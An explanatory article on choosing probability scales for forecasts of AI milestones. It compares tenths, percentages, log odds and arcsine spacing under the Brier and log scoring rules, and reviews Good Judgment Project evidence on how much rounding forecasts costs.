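# Tenths, percentages or log odds: choosing a probability scale for forecasts of AI milestones

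## Probability forecasts, scoring rules and the scales they use

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0% and 100% to an event whose outcome nobody knows yet. Meteorologists developed most of the methods for judging such forecasts, and researchers now collect forecasts of how likely an AI system is to pass a given milestone by a given date. Whoever gives or collects a forecast must choose whether to express it in steps of ten percentage points, in whole percentages, or in odds, which can also express probabilities between whole percentages, such as 0.1%. The choice makes little difference for forecasts near 50%, but it matters for those near 0% or 100%, where many forecasts of AI milestones fall.

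In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027. These are seven mathematics problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the panel's experts put the chance at 10%. Dan Mayland, who works on LEAP and is a superforecaster (someone chosen for a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), put it at 2%.

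His reason, given in FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, was that the question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. For the question to resolve "yes" by the end of 2027, a solution therefore had to be published by the end of 2025. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal AI system, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported as a solution, though a controversial one. The two-year wait would last until at least September 2028, so even if the proof is correct, the 2027 question would still resolve "no". The 2030 version, to which Mayland gave 40%, could still resolve either way.

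### One belief in five notations

Mayland's 2% rounds to 0% on the tenths scale, which allows only 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. It stays 2% as a whole percentage. The same forecast is 1 in 50 as a frequency, 1 to 49 (about 0.0204) as odds, and −3.89 as log odds.

Odds compare the chance that an event happens with the chance that it doesn't:

odds = p / (1 − p)

where p is the probability. It is easy to slip between "1 in 50" and "1 to 50". The frequency counts one case out of fifty, while the odds set that one case against the other forty-nine. For small probabilities the two nearly coincide, but at 50% the odds are 1, and as the probability nears 100% they grow without limit.

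Log odds are the logarithm of the odds:

log odds = ln( p / (1 − p) )

Log odds are zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. (The values here use natural logarithms; dividing by 2.303 gives the base-ten version.) The scale has no end in either direction, so it cannot represent 0% or 100%. Swapping "happens" for "doesn't happen" only changes the sign. In June 2026 Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, showed a 98% chance that an AI system would beat a team of professional human forecasters in a tournament before 2030. That is log odds of +3.89, while Mayland's 2% is −3.89.

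| Probability | Frequency | Odds | Odds as a number | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 0.0010 | −6.91 |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 0.0101 | −4.60 |
| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 to 9 | 0.111 | −2.20 |
| 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 in 10 | 9 to 1 | 9 | +2.20 |
| 99% | 99 in 100 | 99 to 1 | 99 | +4.60 |
| 99.9% | 999 in 1,000 | 999 to 1 | 999 | +6.91 |

A change in a forecast can be small in percentage points but large in log odds, or the reverse. Going from 50% to 60% is a change of ten percentage points but only 0.41 in log odds. Going from 1% to 0.1% is a change of 0.9 percentage points, which most people would consider negligible, but 2.31 in log odds, because the odds shrink about tenfold. An increase of 2.31 in log odds from 50% would bring the forecast to 91%.

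Rounding to the nearest tenth can hide large differences between live forecasts. In late October 2026, Metaculus displayed low probabilities for three questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can match people in all areas. They were 0.5% for human mind uploading arriving before AGI, 1% for human extinction within five years of AGI, and 4.5% for mind uploading within those five years. All three round to 0% on the tenths scale, though the odds for the most likely are more than nine times the odds for the least likely. It is unclear whether anyone knows enough to justify these differences.

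### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be good at calibration, discrimination or both. Good calibration means that events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 20% of the events given 20% happen. Good discrimination means that the events that happen get higher probabilities than the events that don't. A single forecast isn't enough to judge either property. If Mayland's question resolves "no", for example, that outcome fits 2% only slightly better than the experts' 10%.

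A forecaster can be well calibrated without being able to tell which events will happen, or the reverse. Suppose two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each answer ten questions about AI milestones, and three of the ten milestones arrive on time. Ana says 30% every time. Her calibration is perfect, since 30% of the milestones arrived on time, but her forecasts don't indicate which three to expect. Ben says 60% for the three milestones that arrive on time and 40% for the seven that don't. He separates the two groups without a mistake, but he is badly calibrated, because his 60% events happened every time and his 40% events never did.

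Ben's fault is easier to repair. Given a long enough record, a reader could learn that his 60% means "yes" and his 40% means "no", and relabel his answers. Relabelling Ana's forecasts would reveal nothing more, because they are all 30%. Relabelling can't undo rounding to a coarse scale either. Once 4.5% and 0.5% have both become 0%, a reader can't tell them apart, and any information the difference carried about the outcomes is lost.

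### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a number. Many rules that look reasonable reward people for misstating what they believe. The simplest rule gives forecasters the probability they had put on the outcome that occurred, with higher scores better. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, describe this "linear score" as still in common use, but it has a serious flaw in that it rewards exaggeration. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 by reporting 70%, and 0.70 by reporting 100%.

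A scoring rule is proper if, judged by the forecaster's own beliefs, no report has a better expected score than the honest one. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit the meteorologist Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not game, and the computer scientist John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general idea, in 1956.

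Two strictly proper rules dominate in practice. The Brier score is the squared distance between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score looks only at the probability given to what actually happened:

log score = −ln(probability given to the outcome)

Lower is better for both. Here is how a single 70% forecast fares:

| | The event happens | The event doesn't happen | Average if the true chance is 70% |
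|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Log score | −ln 0.7 = 0.357 | −ln 0.3 = 1.204 | 0.611 |

Forecasters get the lowest expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so the forecaster can't change it. The first term is the penalty for reporting something other than q, and it is zero only at p = q. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, notes that this penalty is the same for overstating a probability as for understating it by the same amount. The expected log score is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), so it also reaches its minimum at p = q. However, the log score's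 penalty is generally not symmetric, and the p(1 − p) in the denominator makes the slope much steeper near 0% and 100% for the same gap between p and q.

The Brier and log scores differ most on forecasts that are badly wrong. Giving 0% to an event that then happens earns a Brier score of 1, the worst possible. The log score for the same forecast is infinite, as *A generalisation of the signal-to-noise ratio using proper scoring rules* (2025) notes, and it makes the forecaster's average permanently infinite, however good the other forecasts are. Under the log score, it is therefore dangerous to choose 0% on a tenths scale unless the event is impossible.

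Published scores need careful reading because conventions vary. Machete's general formula sums the squared errors over all possible outcomes and divides by the number of outcomes, which gives (p − o)² for a yes-or-no question. Without the division, these scores double. Petropoulos and colleagues add a minus sign, so higher scores are better. Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* explains that lower scores are better on its site. That site uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the log score, according to Waghmare and Ziegel.

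Ana and Ben can now have their marks. Ana averages 0.21 on the Brier score and Ben 0.16, so Ben wins despite his dreadful calibration. He wins on the log score as well, 0.51 to 0.61. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to take an average Brier score apart and see where such a result comes from:

average Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

*Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) explains the parts. Miscalibration measures how far the observed frequencies stray from the stated probabilities. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events from non-events. Uncertainty is the score for stating the events' overall frequency every time, so it depends only on that frequency. Here it is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Ana's score is 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and Ben's is 0.16 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.16. Ben's discrimination lowers his score by more than his miscalibration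 raises it. The log score has the same kind of split. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) credits Jochen Bröcker with extending the split to every proper score in 2009.

### Three questions about precision

Arguments over probability scales tend to mix up three questions: which probabilities a forecaster can tell apart, what a scoring rule rewards, and what a decision requires. Answering one does little to answer the others.

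How finely a forecaster can distinguish probabilities depends on the person and the evidence. In November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another of the Millennium problems, worked out with the company's AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* reports that James Maynard of Oxford was "98 or 99% certain" that it was correct. Those figures are only one percentage point apart, but the odds are 49 to 1 and 99 to 1, which differ by a factor of about two, and Maynard evidently saw no point in choosing between them. Mayland's own answers to the Millennium question were 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He departed from tenths only for 2027, where he had a rule about dates to reason from. He also warned that when a question is badly defined, a hundred people may forecast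 a hundred different questions, in which case a small gap between two forecasts may reflect how the forecasters read the wording.

Mayland was pleased to find the two-year rule because a bolder forecast would help his Brier score. If the answer is "no", going from the experts' 10% down to 2% improves the score on that question by 0.0096. Going from 2% to 0.1% improves it by only another 0.0004, too little to notice in an average over many questions. That second step improves the log score by 0.019 if the event doesn't happen. If the event does happen, the step worsens the log score by 3.0 and the Brier score by 0.04. Both rules are strictly proper, so propriety gives no reason to prefer one, and Machete found no clear criterion in the literature for choosing between them. The choice still matters because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters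 differently even with unlimited data.

How precise a forecast must be depends on the stakes, and in particular on the probability at which the decision would change. Petropoulos and colleagues recommend a scoring rule that relates in some way to the decision, though the common scores don't account for costs. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a £500 million loss from an AI-related accident. It breaks even if the probability of the accident is 0.2%. It is well worth buying at 1% but not at 0.1%, so a forecast in whole percentages is too coarse, and one in tenths is useless. By contrast, suppose a research group will change its plans only if a milestone is more likely than not. Forecasts of 60% and 80% then lead to the same action, and a tenths scale is enough unless the forecast is close to 50%. The buyer of the precaution has the harder problem, because forecasters may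 be unable to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk.

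## What rounding to tenths costs under each scoring rule

A forecaster who believes 34% but has to answer 30% can expect a slightly worse score, and how much worse depends on the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, the expected loss from rounding to tenths is small at every probability. Under the log score, it is small near 50%, larger near 10%, and infinite for any belief that rounds to 0% or 100%, unless the event really is impossible or certain.

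### The expected loss

Let p be the true probability of an event and q the probability that the forecaster reports. The earlier demonstration that the scores are proper had these letters the other way round. It also showed that misreporting adds the squared gap between p and q to the expected Brier score:

rounding loss (Brier) = (p − q)²

For the log score, subtracting the expected score for reporting p from the expected score for reporting q gives

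rounding loss (log) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This second expression is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, shows that every proper scoring rule has a loss of this kind, the amount forecasters expect to lose by reporting one probability while believing another. Neyman's quadratic score adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", so its losses are twice the Brier losses here.

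The log formula is hard to judge by eye, but it has a simple approximation. Write d for the error, q − p. In these letters, the slope of the expected log score given earlier is d / (q(1 − q)). While d is small, the denominator is close to p(1 − p), and summing the slope from zero up to d gives

rounding loss (log) ≈ d² / (2p(1 − p))

Both losses therefore grow with the square of the error, but the logarithmic loss also has p(1 − p) in its denominator, which is 0.25 at 50% and only 0.0099 at 1%.

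The approximation is rough when the error is a large fraction of p. For a 6% belief reported as 10%, it gives a loss of 0.014 nats, while the exact loss is 0.010. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* bounds its error. For probabilities up to 50%, the exact loss is at least the approximate loss if the denominator uses whichever of p and q is nearer 50%. It is at most three times as large if p is no more than 25% and q is between a third of p and three times p.

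### Small losses under the Brier score

Rounding to the nearest tenth moves a forecast by at most five percentage points, so it raises the expected Brier score by at most 0.05² = 0.0025. If beliefs are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the average increase is 0.1²/12, or about 0.0008. Rounding to whole percentages instead makes both figures a hundred times smaller. For comparison, Ana's and Ben's average Brier scores in the earlier example differed by 0.05, twenty times the maximum increase from rounding to tenths.

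Under the Brier score, the expected loss from rounding depends only on how far the forecast moves, wherever it is on the scale. Rounding 3% to 0% adds 0.0009 to the expected loss, the same as rounding 53% to 50%.

These figures assume that the unrounded forecast was right. A forecaster whose belief is ten percentage points off loses 0.01 before rounding. Rounding to tenths then adds about 0.0008 to that loss on average, provided the rounding errors are unrelated to the errors in belief. Tournament data can show whether real forecasts lose even that much from rounding.

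### Larger losses under the log score

The same rounding errors look quite different under the log score:

| True probability | Reported | Brier loss | Log loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 15% | 10% | 0.0025 | 0.012 |
| 6% | 10% | 0.0016 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.0025 | 0.017 |
| 3% | 0% | 0.0009 | infinite |
| 3% | 1% | 0.0004 | 0.013 |

Moving 6% to 10% is a smaller error than moving 55% to 50%. The Brier score penalizes it less, but the log score penalizes it twice as much. The fifth row shows the serious problem, which is rounding 3% to 0%. If an event has a 3% chance, then 97 times in 100 it doesn't happen, and rounding down improves the log score by 0.03. The other three times the score is infinite, so the expected loss is infinite too. A forecaster could round this way for years before one of these events happens.

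Machete proved that, of two equal errors, the one towards 50% gets the better expected log score. Rounding a 15% belief down to 10% loses 0.012 nats, while rounding it up to 20% loses only 0.008. The best expected log score therefore comes from switching from 10% to 20% at about 14.5%, slightly below the 15% midpoint.

There is no switching point between 0% and 10%, because any belief above zero has a better expected log score as 10% than as 0%. Reporting 1% as 10% loses 0.071 nats, which is large but finite. So a forecaster who maximizes their expected log score on a tenths scale will never answer 0%, and will answer 10% for everything from a one-in-a-million event to a 14% one.

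### Replacing the zero

The usual remedy is a floor, a lowest permitted probability. With a floor of 1%, the forecaster who believes 3% and rounds down loses 0.013 nats instead of an infinite amount.

Lowering the floor to 0.1% increases the loss for the same 3% belief to 0.073 nats, because 0.1% is further from 3%. The lower floor suits a forecaster who believes 0.1% and would lose 0.0067 nats by reporting 1%. Whole percentages need a floor too, because anything under 0.5% rounds to 0%.

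To minimize average loss, the number that stands in for every belief between 0% and 5% should be the average of those beliefs, a rule that Neyman gives for the whole family of losses that proper scores produce. If the beliefs are spread evenly, that is 2.5%. To minimize the worst-case loss, the number should make the losses at the two edges of the range equal. *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2013), a study of detectors that know only roughly how likely a signal is, proves that the largest loss within a group of probabilities always falls at one of its edges. The paper measures loss from decisions, but its proof requires only a curvature property that the log score also has. Applied to the log score, its formula gives 1.9%, with a loss of 0.019 nats for beliefs at either 0% or 5%. Using the 1% floor instead gives a loss of 0.041 nats for a belief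 at 5%.

Another way to avoid reporting zero is to sort forecasts into ten bands (0–10%, 10–20% and so on) and report the middle of each band, from 5% to 95%. Like rounding to tenths, this gives steps of ten points and has the same maximum and average Brier losses, but the log losses differ. A forecaster who believes 3% reports 5% and loses 0.005 nats, and even one whose belief is just above zero loses only 0.051. A forecaster who thinks an event is a toss-up must report 45% or 55%, and also loses 0.005. The bands also merge beliefs as different as 0.1% and 9%.

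### Spacing the values so that every step costs the same

If a scale can have only a limited number of values, moving some of them from where rounding causes little loss to where it causes a lot would lower the largest loss. The spacing that minimizes the largest loss therefore makes the loss the same everywhere.

The Brier score favors equal steps in p, since the loss from rounding depends only on the size of the error. Adler, Tang and Polyanskiy (2022) confirm in *Efficient Representation of Large-Alphabet Probability Distributions* that even spacing gives the smallest worst-case squared loss. By this criterion, tenths are nearly the best eleven values for a forecaster scored by Brier, and need only a small adjustment at the ends.

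Under the log score, an error of d in a probability p loses approximately d²/(2p(1 − p)). This loss is the same at every p if d is proportional to √(p(1 − p)). The function arcsin(√p) turns errors of that size into equal steps, because its slope is 1/(2√(p(1 − p))). Its value is an angle that runs from 0° for a probability of 0%, through 45° for 50%, to 90° for 100%.

Log odds stretch the ends of the scale much further. Their slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), without the square root, so equal steps in log odds shrink in proportion to p(1 − p). Starting from the same five-point step at 50%, the two rules give:

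| Near this probability | Equal steps in p | Equal steps in arcsin(√p) | Equal steps in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 5 points | 3 points | 1.8 points |
| 1% | 5 points | 1 point | 0.2 points |

Under the log score, equal steps in probability are too coarse near 0 and 1, while equal steps in log odds are finer there than they need to be. By the approximation, the same rounding error in log odds lowers the expected score by about 1/25 as much at 1% as at 50%.

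*Learning the Switching Rate by Discretising Bernoulli Sources Online* (de Rooij and van Erven, 2009) uses the arcsine spacing. Its algorithm follows the advice of several experts and has to learn how often to switch between them. It tries a limited list of candidates for the switching rate, a probability p. The candidates are evenly spaced in arcsin(√p), with one extra near each end. The paper proves that the log loss from using a neighbouring candidate is at most 2.4 times the square of the spacing, wherever the true rate lies. The Fisher information is constant on this scale, so outcomes distinguish neighbouring values equally well all along it.

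Neyman recommends the log score to people who care about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. The log score gives that difference more weight than the Brier score does, but less than the spacing on a log-odds scale suggests. Reporting 0.1% as 1%, a tenfold exaggeration, lowers the expected log score by 0.0067 nats, about as much as reporting 50% as 44%.

### Three scales with eleven values each

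The difference is easier to see on complete scales. The comparison below is an original calculation from the two loss formulas, not a published result. Each scale has eleven values, symmetric about 50%:

- **Tenths:** 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, with the mirror images up to 100%.
- **Arcsine midpoints:** about 0.5, 4.5, 12, 23, 36 and 50%, with mirror images up to 99.5%. These come from dividing the 90° of arcsin(√p) into eleven equal bands and taking the middle of each.
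- **Equal log odds:** about 0.1, 0.4, 1.6, 6, 20 and 50%, with mirror images up to 99.9%. Each step multiplies the odds by about four.

A fourth row shows the tenths scale with 1% and 99% in place of 0% and 100%. The plain tenths scale uses ordinary rounding. On the other scales, each belief is rounded to the value that gives the smallest loss under the scoring rule being used. The averages assume that beliefs are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

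| Scale | Largest Brier loss | Average Brier loss | Largest log loss | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenths | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | infinite | infinite |
| Tenths, ending at 1% and 99% | 0.0025 | 0.0008 | 0.026 | 0.0034 |
| Arcsine midpoints | 0.0050 | 0.0011 | 0.011 | 0.0034 |
| Equal log odds | 0.022 | 0.0050 | 0.052 | 0.013 |

The tenths scale does well under the Brier score, and the loss from rounding is the same at every midpoint between tenths. Under the log score, it fails for every forecast that rounds to 0% or 100%. Changing those two values to 1% and 99% fixes most of the problem. The largest log loss is then at about 4%, where a forecaster has to choose between 1% and 10%.

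The arcsine scale is meant to equalize log losses, and it comes very close. At the five switching points below 50%, the losses range from 0.0102 to 0.0105 nats, with the highest near 2%. Under the Brier score, the scale is weakest around 43%, where the gap between 36% and 50% is wider than a tenth. Its average log loss is no better than that of the repaired tenths scale, but its largest log loss is less than half as big.

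The log-odds scale has the lowest losses in the far tails and the highest in the middle. It has nothing between 20% and 50%, so a forecaster who believes 35% must be about fifteen points out, whichever way they go. That costs 0.022 in Brier score, nine times the most that tenths can cost. The largest log loss, 0.052 nats, falls at about 34%, where the losses from saying 20% and 50% are equal. The gap between 50% and 80% has the same problem. Here is how some individual beliefs fare under the log score:

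| True probability | Tenths, ending at 1% and 99% | Arcsine midpoints | Equal log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1%, loses 0.0067 | 0.5%, loses 0.0025 | 0.1%, loses nothing |
| 1% | 1%, loses nothing | 0.5%, loses 0.0019 | 1.6%, loses 0.0012 |
| 3% | 1%, loses 0.013 | 4.5%, loses 0.0030 | 1.6%, loses 0.0053 |
| 12% | 10%, loses 0.0021 | 12%, loses under 0.0001 | 20%, loses 0.023 |
| 34% | 30%, loses 0.0037 | 36%, loses 0.0008 | 50%, loses 0.052 |

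Plain tenths round the three low Metaculus probabilities (0.5%, 1% and 4.5%) to the same value. The log-odds scale keeps them distinct, recording them as 0.4%, 1.6% and 6%. The arcsine scale records both 0.5% and 1% as 0.5% but keeps 4.5% separate. If the true chance is 1%, recording it as 0.5% increases the expected log loss by only 0.0019 nats.

Mayland's answers on the Millennium problems, 2%, 40% and 80%, are a less tidy test. If each were exactly right, rounding to the log-odds scale would lose 0.021 nats in total, nearly all of it from rounding 40% to 50%. Rounding to the arcsine scale would lose 0.015, and rounding to tenths ending at 1% and 99% would lose only 0.004. But two of his three answers were already tenths, so the result may reflect his habits more than the merits of using tenths.

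Adding more values would make the rounding loss acceptably small on any of these scales, except one that still allows a zero. Varshney and Varshney's 2013 analysis implies that, with well-chosen values, the largest loss is inversely proportional to the square of the number of values, so doubling the values quarters the loss. The log-odds scale would need about 25 values over the same range to bring its largest log loss down to that of the eleven arcsine values.

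### When equal log-odds steps would be the best choice

Averaging over evenly spread beliefs understates the usefulness of the log-odds scale, which is meant for forecasts near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who mostly answers questions about remote possibilities rarely needs a value at 30%. How heavily would the questions have to favor probabilities near 0% and 100% before equal steps in log odds gave the lowest average log loss?

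Varshney and Varshney (2008), in *Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing*, supply the method. They considered a decision maker who can keep only a few probabilities in mind, such as a referee who sorts players into a handful of categories by how often they commit fouls. When the number of values is large, the best density of values around p is proportional to

(steepness of the loss at p × frequency of beliefs near p)^(1/3)

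Because of the cube root, values should be denser where probabilities are more common or errors are more serious, but less than proportionally so. Varshney and Varshney measured loss by the quality of the referee's decisions. With evenly spread probabilities and equally serious mistakes, their best sets of three and four values lay closer to 50% than evenly spaced values would.

If we put the log score's steepness, 1/(2p(1 − p)), into their formula, which they do not do, we can see which mix of beliefs each scale suits. If beliefs are spread evenly, 2% of them lie below 1% or above 99%, and the best spacing is between equal steps in p and equal steps in arcsin(√p). Equal steps in arcsin(√p) are best when about 13% of beliefs are that extreme, and equal steps in log odds between 0.1% and 99.9% are best when about 89% are. The formula is only approximate for a scale with as few as eleven values,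 but the gap between 13% and 89% is too wide for that to matter much.

Adler and colleagues worked on compressing long lists of probabilities, such as the frequencies of words in books, where nearly all the values are tiny. In a list of 100,000 words, the average probability is 0.001%. For such a list, the spacing with the best worst-case performance under the log loss is even in arcsinh(√(cx)), where x is the probability and c is a large number that grows with the length of the list. Very close to zero this function behaves like a square root, as arcsin(√p) does, but over most of its range it is practically logarithmic. Under the log score, spacing AI forecasts evenly in log odds would be better only if they included a similar concentration of remote possibilities.

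## Do forecasters' finer distinctions carry information?

Real forecasters who say 34% don't know that the chance is 34% rather than 30%. If the last digit is guesswork, rounding it away loses no information, and foreign policy analysts have often argued that it is. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites a leading intelligence textbook in which Mark Lowenthal asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance apart from greater conviction. If nothing else separates them, even the tenths scale is too fine.

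### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman and colleagues tested this on data from the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers for forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. They used 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions about topics such as elections, China's economic growth and North Korean nuclear tests.

The forecasters could choose how precise to be. Multiples of ten made up 49% of their forecasts and other multiples of five made up 25%, so a tenths scale would have left about half the forecasts unchanged. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) counted how many different probabilities each person used in a year in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*. The average was 22 in the project's second year and 30 in each of the next two.

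To find out whether the detail was worth having, Friedman and colleagues removed it and scored the forecasts again. They divided the scale into equal bins and replaced every forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, for example, the only possible forecasts are 16.7%, 50% and 83.3%. The numbers of bins match the ways in which US intelligence reports express uncertainty:

- **Two bins:** verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not.
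- **Three bins:** low, moderate and high confidence.
- **Seven bins:** a list of phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". Official guidance from 2015 makes these bins unequal, with narrow ones at the ends.

A single event settles every forecast on a question, so thousands of forecasts on the same question are not thousands of independent tests. Friedman and colleagues therefore averaged the Brier scores within each question, worked out the percentage change from rounding, and treated the question as the unit of analysis. That reduced the sample from 888,328 to 380. The table gives the increase in Brier score, where an increase means worse forecasts:

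| | Two bins | Three bins | Seven equal bins | Seven unequal bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, mean | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| All forecasters, median | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Superforecasters, mean | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% | 6.1% |
| Superforecasters, median | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% | 1.7% |

Only the 1.9% figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who worked alone and without training were the least accurate group, and even they lost 15% on average with two bins, though only 0.5% with seven equal bins.

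The results also bear on Lowenthal's question, since the difference between 60% and 70% seems to have carried some information, though not much. One of the seven equal bins runs from 57% to 71%, so it merges 60% and 70% into a single forecast of about 64%. Rounding the forecasts in that bin worsened the average Brier score by 2.3%.

The last two columns use the same number of values, but the superforecasters lost far less with the unequal bins. Their low Brier scores imply that many of their forecasts were close to 0% or 100%, and with equal bins the lowest value they could give was 7.1%.

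### Why the superforecasters' losses look so large

A loss of 562% is smaller than it sounds because it is a percentage of the superforecasters' median Brier score, which was only 0.032. The median for all forecasters was 0.121.

Suppose a superforecaster gives 1% to an event that doesn't happen, for a Brier score of 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to the midpoint of one of seven equal bins changes it to 7.1% and the score to 0.0051, which is about 5,000% worse. If another forecaster gives the same event 30%, the score is 0.09. The same rounding changes that forecast to 35.7% and the score to 0.128, which is only 42% worse, although the absolute increase is more than seven times as large.

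Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) show this with real forecasts in an earlier draft of the study, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*. They looked at "lay-ups", their term for forecasts of 5% or less made in the last two weeks before a question closed. The superforecasters' median score on these was 0.00021, and rounding to seven equal bins raised it by a median of 2,311%. That takes it to about 0.0051, which is the square of 7.1%.

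The medians for all the superforecasters' forecasts give a better idea of the size of the loss. A 10.2% increase on a Brier score of 0.032 is about 0.003, though this is rough because the two medians may come from different questions. For seven equal steps, the formula for the Brier loss gives an average of 0.0017 and a maximum of 0.0051, so 0.003 is about what one would expect if the superforecasters' probabilities were close to right.

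### Forecasts near 0% and 100%

Low-probability forecasts of AI milestones would mostly fall in the lowest of the seven equal bins, from 0% to 14%. Friedman and colleagues found that rounding forecasts in this bin and the highest one improved ordinary forecasters' log scores by 7.5% on the median question but worsened superforecasters' by 55%. The mean change was a 1.1% improvement for ordinary forecasters and a 70.4% worsening for superforecasters, though the latter was not statistically significant. In the other five bins, rounding worsened both groups' log scores.

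Forecasts of exactly 0% or 100% made up 19% of the data. Friedman and colleagues first changed them to 1% and 99% to keep the log score finite. Rounding still helped the ordinary forecasters after this change.

Rounding probably improved ordinary forecasters' log scores because they were overconfident and it pulled their extreme forecasts back towards 50%. Moving a forecast from 1% to 7.1% improves the expected log score if such events happen more than about 3.2% of the time, and they seem to have happened at least that often.

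Forecasters' finer distinctions can carry information even when rounding improves their scores. Suppose a forecaster's 1% events happen 5% of the time and their 10% events happen 12% of the time, with equal numbers of each. Their average log score is 0.304, where lower is better. Rounding both forecasts to 7.1% improves it to 0.292, but relabelling them as 5% and 12% improves it to 0.283. The forecaster could tell the two groups apart but gave them the wrong probabilities. A rounding test can't show this because it measures only the combined effect of correcting the probabilities and merging the groups.

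The same problem affects the superforecasters' 55% loss. It shows that 7.1% was too high for most of their extreme forecasts, but not that they could tell 1% from 4%. Perhaps replacing all those forecasts with 2% would have barely reduced their accuracy. The 2015 draft by Friedman and colleagues, which covers 288 questions, comes closer to testing this because it breaks down the results for the unequal bins. Giving one value to everything from 0% to 5% raised the superforecasters' Brier score by a median of 0.4%, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The mean was 27%, but a few tiny scores can produce a mean that large. So the evidence that even superforecasters make useful distinctions below 5% is weak.

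### How many values can a forecaster use?

Friedman and colleagues also estimated how many bins each forecaster needs. They rounded the person's forecasts to two bins, then three, and so on. The threshold B* is the smallest number of bins at which the median loss from rounding is no longer statistically greater than zero.

In the 2018 study by Friedman and colleagues, B* averaged 11.3 for superforecasters, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The 2015 draft gives an average of 3.8 for everyone who made at least 25 forecasts. But B* also depends on how many forecasts a person made, because a larger sample can reveal a smaller loss. People who answered more questions had a higher B*, and Friedman and colleagues say they can't tell how much of that came from experience and how much from sample size. The averages therefore don't establish that superforecasters need the eleven values of the tenths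 scale, or that most people could manage with four.

An ideal forecaster who knew the exact probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, would incur the average Brier loss of 0.0008 calculated earlier by rounding to tenths. On any one question, however, the change depends on the outcome and typically varies by about 0.024, nearly thirty times as much. An ordinary one-sided test of the average, at the 5% level, would therefore need about 2,200 independent questions to have an even chance of detecting the loss. The required number rises with the square of the number of values on the scale, so detecting the loss from rounding to whole percentages would take over 200,000 questions. The change varies less for forecasts near 0% and 100%, so these need fewer questions, but the tournament had only 380.

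B* can also be too high, for example when a forecaster says 1% for events that happen 5% of the time. Rounding to eleven bins changes the forecast to 4.5%. This worsens the Brier score by 0.002 in 95 cases out of 100 and improves it by 0.07 in the other five, so rounding improves the score on average but makes it worse in most cases. The test behind B* ranks the changes by size, and the result depends little on how big the largest ones are, so this forecaster's overconfident 1% would count as useful precision.

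The study's comparisons between people are still informative. Volunteers whom the project randomly assigned to an hour of training in probability had thresholds about 0.6 bins higher than the others, after adjustment for their accuracy and other traits, and working in a team added about 0.5. Education and numeracy made no detectable difference. The share of a person's forecasts that weren't multiples of ten also made no detectable difference, so someone who says 37% is not necessarily better at telling probabilities apart than someone who says 40%.

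### Losses too small to detect

Mellers and colleagues report that rounding superforecasters' predictions to the nearest tenth significantly reduced their accuracy. Earlier tests had found no significant loss from the same rounding for ordinary forecasters, which suggests but does not establish that most people's second digit is noise.

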